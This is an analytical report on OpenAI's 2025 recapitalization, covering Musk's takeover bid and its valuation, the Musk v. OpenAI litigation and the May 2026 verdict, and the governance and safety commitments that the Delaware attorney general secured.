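When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, OpenAI put the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion, or 26 percent of $500 billion. Bloomberg Law reported that Microsoft received 27 percent. The nonprofit's stake was worth a third more than Musk had offered, but the two figures measure different things, so the higher figure does not by itself show that the outcome was better than his bid.

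Musk offered to buy both the nonprofit's financial claim on OpenAI's business and its control of that business. Buyers usually pay extra for control because it lets them choose managers, set strategy and decide what happens to the technology. Toberoff stressed this when he announced the bid, writing to the attorneys general that the charity should be paid for losing "control over the most transformative technology of our time".

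Subtracting the value of the nonprofit's financial claim from Musk's bid gives a rough estimate of what control could have been worth. If a 25 percent stake was a fair substitute for that claim, the claim was worth $75 billion at the February 2025 valuation, which leaves about $22 billion of the bid for control. At the October 2024 valuation, the same calculation leaves $58 billion. The range is too wide to price control accurately, but control could have been a large part of what Musk was trying to buy.

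The nonprofit kept control in the recapitalization through its power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors, so the $130 billion was the value of its shares alone. A fair comparison would add the value of control. It would also allow for the rise in OpenAI's valuation since February, which was unrelated to the terms the nonprofit obtained. Finally, it would account for the nonprofit holding a large block of shares in one company, which can lose much of their value before they are sold, instead of cash it could spend immediately.

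Control of OpenAI is also worth different things to different owners. Musk could have used it to run the business as he chose. The nonprofit cannot easily make money from control without selling it, but can use it to slow or stop a dangerous product, which no amount of cash would have allowed. Because the nonprofit's purpose concerns how AGI turns out, this is a strong reason to prefer the recapitalization to the bid, provided that its control is real.

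Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected to the arrangement after OpenAI announced in September 2025 that the nonprofit would hold a stake of more than $100 billion. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, argued that the nonprofit had not shown that it could impose its values on the business. If he is right, the recapitalization looks much less favorable to the charity, because its power over the business would add little to its 26 percent stake.

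The stake's value has continued to grow. OpenAI's lawyer put the nonprofit's assets at roughly $200 billion in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That is about twice what Musk offered and about 23 percent of the $852 billion valuation reported a few weeks earlier, although a rounded figure given in court is not a precise measure of the stake. The board could not have known the later value when it refused Musk, so the increase is weak evidence that the refusal was wise.

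### The bid in court

The bid came six days after a hearing on Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, where Gonzalez Rogers indicated that she would probably deny it. OpenAI quickly filed the letter of intent with the court. It argued that the offer exposed the injunction request as "an improper bid to undermine a competitor", according to Law360.

OpenAI also argued that the bid undermined Musk's case, according to Silicon Republic's *Musk says he'll withdraw OpenAI bid if it doesn't go private* (2025). In November he had asked the judge to stop any transfer of the nonprofit's material assets, and now he wanted the nonprofit to transfer all of them to a group that included his company. Musk's offer to withdraw the bid makes his position more consistent than OpenAI suggested, since he could want the assets to stay in the charity and also think the charity should get the best price if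 they had to leave. But OpenAI was right that he stood to gain either way, because an injunction would have held back a competitor and a successful bid would have given him that competitor's most valuable assets.

After the judge denied the injunction in March 2025, OpenAI filed counterclaims on April 9 that centered on the bid. It called the offer a "fake takeover bid" and sued Musk and xAI for unfair and fraudulent business practices under California's Unfair Competition Law, and for interfering with its relationships with investors, employees and customers. It asked for compensation, punitive damages and an order to stop further interference.

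OpenAI gave several reasons for thinking that the offer was a sham:

- The letter contained no evidence that the buyers had the money.
- The buyers said they had based the price partly on OpenAI's projections, which OpenAI had never published or given them.
- Ron Baron, whose fund was among the buyers, said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI.
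- The price was a joke about 974 Praf, a character in a science fiction novel by Iain Banks.

Baron's interview is the best of this evidence because he was one of the buyers and suggested a purpose other than buying the assets. The joke about the price is much weaker evidence because OpenAI took it from a newspaper columnist. OpenAI also complained that the buyers had not inspected the business, but buyers often do that after sending a letter of intent, and these buyers asked for permission to do so in theirs.

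OpenAI said that the bid had cost it money because the board had to commission legal and financial analyses and take up employees' time. It also said that the publicity could make fundraising more expensive and that Musk was trying to artificially raise the floor for the nonprofit's valuation. This last complaint is odd because the nonprofit was one of the parties making it, and a charity ordinarily benefits from a higher price for its assets, at the expense of whoever wants to buy them cheaply. OpenAI would answer that a false price could derail a restructuring the nonprofit needed, but the complaint shows how closely the charity's lawyers identified its interests with those of the business.

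On August 12, 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss either of OpenAI's counterclaims (BNN Bloomberg, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025; Swift, *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, 2025). California's litigation privilege generally protects statements made as part of a lawsuit, but she found that Musk's promotion of the bid in the media was too far removed from his arguments in court to qualify (Mealey's, *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says*, 2025). The ruling did not decide whether the bid was a sham, because at that stage OpenAI only had to allege facts that would make it one.

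At trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk about recruiting investors for the bid, including with a text message inviting Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, to join. Musk replied that Altman and Brockman had been trying to "steal a charity" and that his group had meant to stop them, according to Courthouse News' *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*. The Mendocino Voice reported that Savitt implied through his questions that Musk would have run the assets for profit.

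Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, gave the clearest explanation of the group's offer. He testified that Altman was on both sides of the restructuring and was trying to get the nonprofit's assets at a discount. The group wanted to "create a market bid that would need to be considered by the attorney general", according to The Verge's *The craziest part of Musk v. Altman*. This matches Toberoff's letter of January 2025 and Chan Loui's point about a floor. It also suggests the bid was useful to Musk whether or not OpenAI accepted it.

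Questioned without the jury present, Birchall said the price had come from the legal team and that he could not remember who chose it. He had called the investors himself but remembered little of what they discussed. "You're not very convincing today", Gonzalez Rogers told him. The next day she said she would strike his testimony about the bid because he had no personal knowledge of it (Swift, 2026, *Musk fixer's testimony about $97bn bid for OpenAI will be struck*).

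OpenAI's counterclaims remained open after the judge dismissed Musk's claims on May 18. Musk answered them on August 10, 2026, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). One of his defenses was "unclean hands", the principle that a court may refuse certain remedies to a party that has itself acted unfairly in the matter. As of August, the court had not decided whether the bid was genuine.

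### Moelis and the effect on Delaware's review

Jennings had her own reason to examine the price, because one of her three aims in the review was fair treatment for the nonprofit, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. She had her financial adviser, Moelis & Company, analyze the transaction independently of the advisers OpenAI had promised to use. This analysis addressed one of Musk's concerns, that insiders would set the price, without requiring an auction of the charity's assets.

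Jennings's announcement of October 28, 2025, did not include a valuation by Moelis or explain how the bank treated the nonprofit's old claim on profits or its control. The public therefore cannot check whether Moelis used Musk's bid as a benchmark, adjusted it for control or dismissed it as a competitor's tactic. Jennings did secure access for the nonprofit to the PBC's research, intellectual property, models and staff, which adds value to the deal beyond the $130 billion figure.

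There is no public evidence that Musk's bid changed the outcome of Delaware's review. Jennings did not mention the bid when she announced her decision, and attributed OpenAI's choice to keep the nonprofit in control to "engagement and prompting" by her office and Bonta's. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, just above Musk's price. The rise in OpenAI's valuation is enough to explain that figure, since a 20 percent stake in a $500 billion company would be worth $100 billion. The bid may have made a low price harder to defend, as Chan Loui expected, but by the time Jennings reached her decision, OpenAI was no longer asking the nonprofit to give up control.

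## How the court and the attorney general judged the charitable purpose

Neither Judge Gonzalez Rogers nor Attorney General Jennings ruled on whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose. Gonzalez Rogers had to determine what OpenAI's founders had promised Musk in return for his money, but the case ended before she did. Jennings focused on how OpenAI would pursue its purpose in the future.

### The emails behind the "toss-up"

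Musk had no gift agreement to show the court, so he relied on emails to prove that his donations had created a trust. The emails appear in the March 2025 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2015 Altman described his plans for a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all." In March 2016 Brockman wrote to him about the organization's altruistic aims, and Musk replied, "Sounds good." A month later Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that the power of AI would be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person".

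These emails show that the founders shared an aim, but not that they agreed on a binding condition. Musk's ultimatum of September 2017 comes closer to one, because he refused to give more money until his co-founders made "a firm commitment to stay". But he had already given most of his $38 million, so a promise made in late 2017 could hardly have set the terms for that money. Slightly less than $10 million came after he left the board in February 2018, all of it for rent.

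OpenAI produced an email implying that Musk had himself considered turning the organization into a for-profit. It also argued there was no evidence that anyone had solicited his donations on the terms he described. Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and called Musk's emails "highly suggestive", but she did not think they showed that he would probably win, and she called his chances a "toss-up".

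A judge deciding on a preliminary injunction also considers whether the plaintiff faces irreparable harm, which side would suffer more, and what the public interest requires. Federal courts in California let a strong showing on one factor make up for a weaker one on another. This did not help Musk, because the judge found that his other three factors all depended on whether a trust existed:

- **Public interest:** If there was a trust, the public would benefit from preventing a breach. She pointed to OpenAI's founding documents, which state that it was not organized "for the private gain of any person".
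- **Balance of hardships:** Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in briefly freezing its corporate form.
- **Irreparable harm:** Donors to a nonprofit get tax deductions, and she agreed that using this public subsidy to fund a conversion to a for-profit would do lasting damage. In a footnote, however, she wrote that Musk's $97.4 billion bid undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

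The decision was closer than the headlines about Musk's defeat suggested. In the same order, the judge set out an alternative test, under which a plaintiff can win an injunction by raising "serious questions" on the merits if the hardships tip sharply in his favor. A toss-up over whether the trust existed looks very much like a serious question, but she presumably thought the hardships tipped towards Musk only if it did exist.

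The judge offered to hold a trial on the trust claim in the fall of 2025 because an unlawful conversion by OpenAI could cause harm. The less urgent claims would be put on hold, since the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028. But jury selection did not begin until April 27, 2026, six months after the recapitalization had closed. A trial could no longer prevent the recapitalization, so Musk had to ask the judge to undo it.

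### What survived before trial

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss most of the claims. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a claim can survive without proof. On May 1, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) ruled in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* that the emails did not amount to an express contract. She let Musk argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one, and she kept his claims of fraud and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. She also kept the trust claim, based on her March order.

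The judge dismissed the false advertising claim because Musk had helped write the public statements he said had misled him. She rejected an amicus brief from former OpenAI employees because it made factual assertions that did not help with the legal questions before her.

In January 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered whether Musk had enough evidence for a trial. OpenAI argued that he had only supported its general mission and that such a gift creates no trust. Judge Gonzalez Rogers answered that a trust's purpose can be broad and can overlap with what the charity already does, so Musk could have required OpenAI to remain nonprofit and open-source. She found that whether he had done so was a disputed fact to be decided at trial.

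She also gave fuller reasons for letting a donor sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court allowed people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust to enforce it. The court found "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". That decision supports the view that Musk's claim could proceed alongside the states' reviews.

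The most damaging new evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if three months later they became a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social mission, "then it was a lie". He thought that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

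The notes are strong evidence for fraud because they suggest that Brockman privately doubted what he was telling Musk. They are weaker evidence for a trust because that depended on the terms of Musk's gifts, and he had made most of them by then. OpenAI also didn't announce its for-profit arm until 16 months later.

In a March 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge let Musk pursue his claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of duty but threw out his claim that it had interfered with a contract, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward* (2026).

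### The trial

Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into one phase on liability and another on remedies, and used the jury only to advise her, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) explained. On April 17 she criticized both sides for their "constantly shifting" positions. She also doubted that she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted, according to Atkins's *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears* (2026). Even if he had won, he might not have been able to undo the recapitalization or remove Altman.

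The jury heard claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and the related claim against Microsoft. Musk's lawyers now had messages from before his first donation, which Law360 reported in *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). In 2015 Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman told him that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit.

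These messages are better evidence than the 2017 emails that Musk's gifts were conditional, because he sent his before he gave any money. But the phrase "the wrong direction" is vague, and most large donors ask how a charity will be run. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts came with "no strings attached", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). They also said that OpenAI had spent the money years before Musk sued.

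Musk made his case harder when he testified that he had supported creating a for-profit entity. KTVU reported that he objected to it overshadowing the nonprofit and enriching Altman and Brockman. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The comparison is fair to Musk's argument, but it leaves the jury to decide how large the for-profit may become, and none of Musk's emails with the founders set a limit.

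Musk's lawyers had more evidence on private gain. They told the jury that Brockman had a $30 billion stake in the for-profit, and that Altman owned stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies that had since made deals with OpenAI, including Helion Energy and Cerebras. OpenAI's lawyers pointed to the nonprofit's stake, by then worth about $200 billion, as evidence that the charity had done well.

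AI safety was the main issue for Attorney General Jennings, but the judge kept it almost entirely out of the trial. She said there might one day be a trial about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". She repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on safety and did not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it.

The states' reviews were only a small part of the known testimony. They could not have affected the verdict, because the jury decided only the question of timing.

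### The verdict and the appeal

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed his federal case on August 5, 2024, so the claim was too late if he had known enough about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021. He said he realized what was happening only in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. His lawyers argued that this deal removed the caps on investors' profits. The January order describes a cap that rose by 20 percent a year, fast enough that it would eventually do little to limit profits.

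The evidence from before August 2021 worked against Musk. Altman had sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. That March, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk had a reasonable reply to some of this. There was no evidence that Altman had told him about the size of the profit cap or the transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property to the for-profit, and Altman had assured him that investors "should never expect a profit". But Musk's comment about Microsoft, written eleven months before the cutoff, is hard to explain away, because a donor who believes that a company has captured his charity has good reason to investigate.

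On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. They found that he had known about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, Swift and Miller (2026) reported in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's findings as the court's own, Gold and Delouya reported in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. She dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft.

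The remedies phase began while the jury was deliberating, and the verdict interrupted it. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, had been testifying for an hour. He traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, more than 3,500 times the amount Musk gave.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken one, so Law360 overstated the verdict when it wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching the trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called it "substantive", and he was right that the jury had rejected Musk's account of what he knew and when. But Savitt also treated the verdict as proof that OpenAI was a "mission-driven organization", which the jury had not considered.

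The judge told the parties she would follow her oral dismissal with a brief written ruling. Musk said the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that he would have a hard time because when he knew enough is a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. In addition, a party can ordinarily appeal only after the trial court has finished the whole case or entered a separate judgment on part of it. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk were still open in August 2026.

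### How OpenAI came to keep nonprofit control

OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025, that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice credited this change to pressure from Jennings and Bonta. This account is plausible, although Jennings had an interest in taking credit, because OpenAI had been in talks with both offices and either attorney general could have sued to block OpenAI's original plan.

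Musk's lawsuit may also have contributed to OpenAI's decision. In March, Gonzalez Rogers had offered an early trial, and four days before the announcement she let most of his main claims proceed. That ruling came too late to have produced a new corporate structure, but the prospect of a trial would have given OpenAI another reason to drop the most controversial part of its plan.

The new plan was more than the "cosmetic restructuring" that Musk's lawyers called it (Law360, *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*), because the nonprofit would now choose the people who ran the business. But the PBC's directors would still have to consider shareholders' interests, and Jennings spent the next five months negotiating how much weight they could give those interests.

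### The commitments of October 2025

Jennings had three aims: to put the safety mission ahead of profit, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to get it fair treatment in the deal. She issued her Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, on condition that OpenAI accept these commitments:

- Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and must follow the OpenAI Charter, the company's published principles, in carrying it out.
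- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee stays part of the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. He can attend all PBC board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
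- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter's position, must not also be PBC directors.
- The nonprofit has access to the PBC's research, models, staff and other support.
- OpenAI must tell Jennings in advance about significant changes in its governance.

The third commitment changes the ordinary rule for a PBC the most. It bars OpenAI's directors from weighing profit against the mission when a decision concerns safety or security, though they can still do so on everything else, such as prices or whether to publish a model's code.

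The list omits open source, which was half of Musk's complaint. Jennings described OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, the wording from the 2020 amendment to its certificate. Gonzalez Rogers had quoted the original 2015 certificate, which promised to "seek to open source" the technology. They used different versions because an attorney general normally enforces the current certificate, while a donor's trust would depend on what he was told when he gave.

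### Will the commitments work?

The main doubt is whether the nonprofit will use its powers against the business, a question Robert Weissman of Public Citizen raised before the deal closed. The best reason for doubt is that in November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to remove Altman as chief executive, but soon had to take him back.

The membership of the two boards adds to this doubt, because only two of the nonprofit's directors must be independent of the PBC's board and the others may be supervising themselves. The nonprofit also owns about a quarter of the PBC, so halting a profitable model would reduce its own wealth. The commitments give Jennings advance notice of governance changes but no veto over them.

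The reply is that the new powers are easier to use than the power to fire a chief executive, because stopping one release is a much smaller step and the committee does not have to show that the model broke the company's rules. Its chair should know what the PBC's directors know, which makes it harder for the business to hide a problem from him. If the nonprofit fails to act, Jennings and Bonta can still try to enforce its charitable purpose, and the written commitments give them specific terms to cite.

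This arrangement is better for the charity than the December 2024 plan. The power to halt releases is the most valuable part because it applies before any harm occurs. But using it depends on a small committee being willing to cost OpenAI and the nonprofit a great deal of money.

| | Gonzalez Rogers | Jennings |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | An alleged trust over Musk's donations | OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which covers all its assets |
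| Evidence | The founders' messages, Brockman's notes and trial testimony | The restructuring plan, with advice from outside lawyers and Moelis |
| Standard | Probable success for the injunction; at trial, whether Musk had sued in time | Priority for safety, nonprofit control and fair treatment of the nonprofit |
| Remedy | None; Musk wanted money for the nonprofit, Altman's removal and an end to the recapitalization | Commitments on governance, safety and access to technology |
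| Result | Dismissal on May 18, 2026, without a decision on the trust | Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025 |
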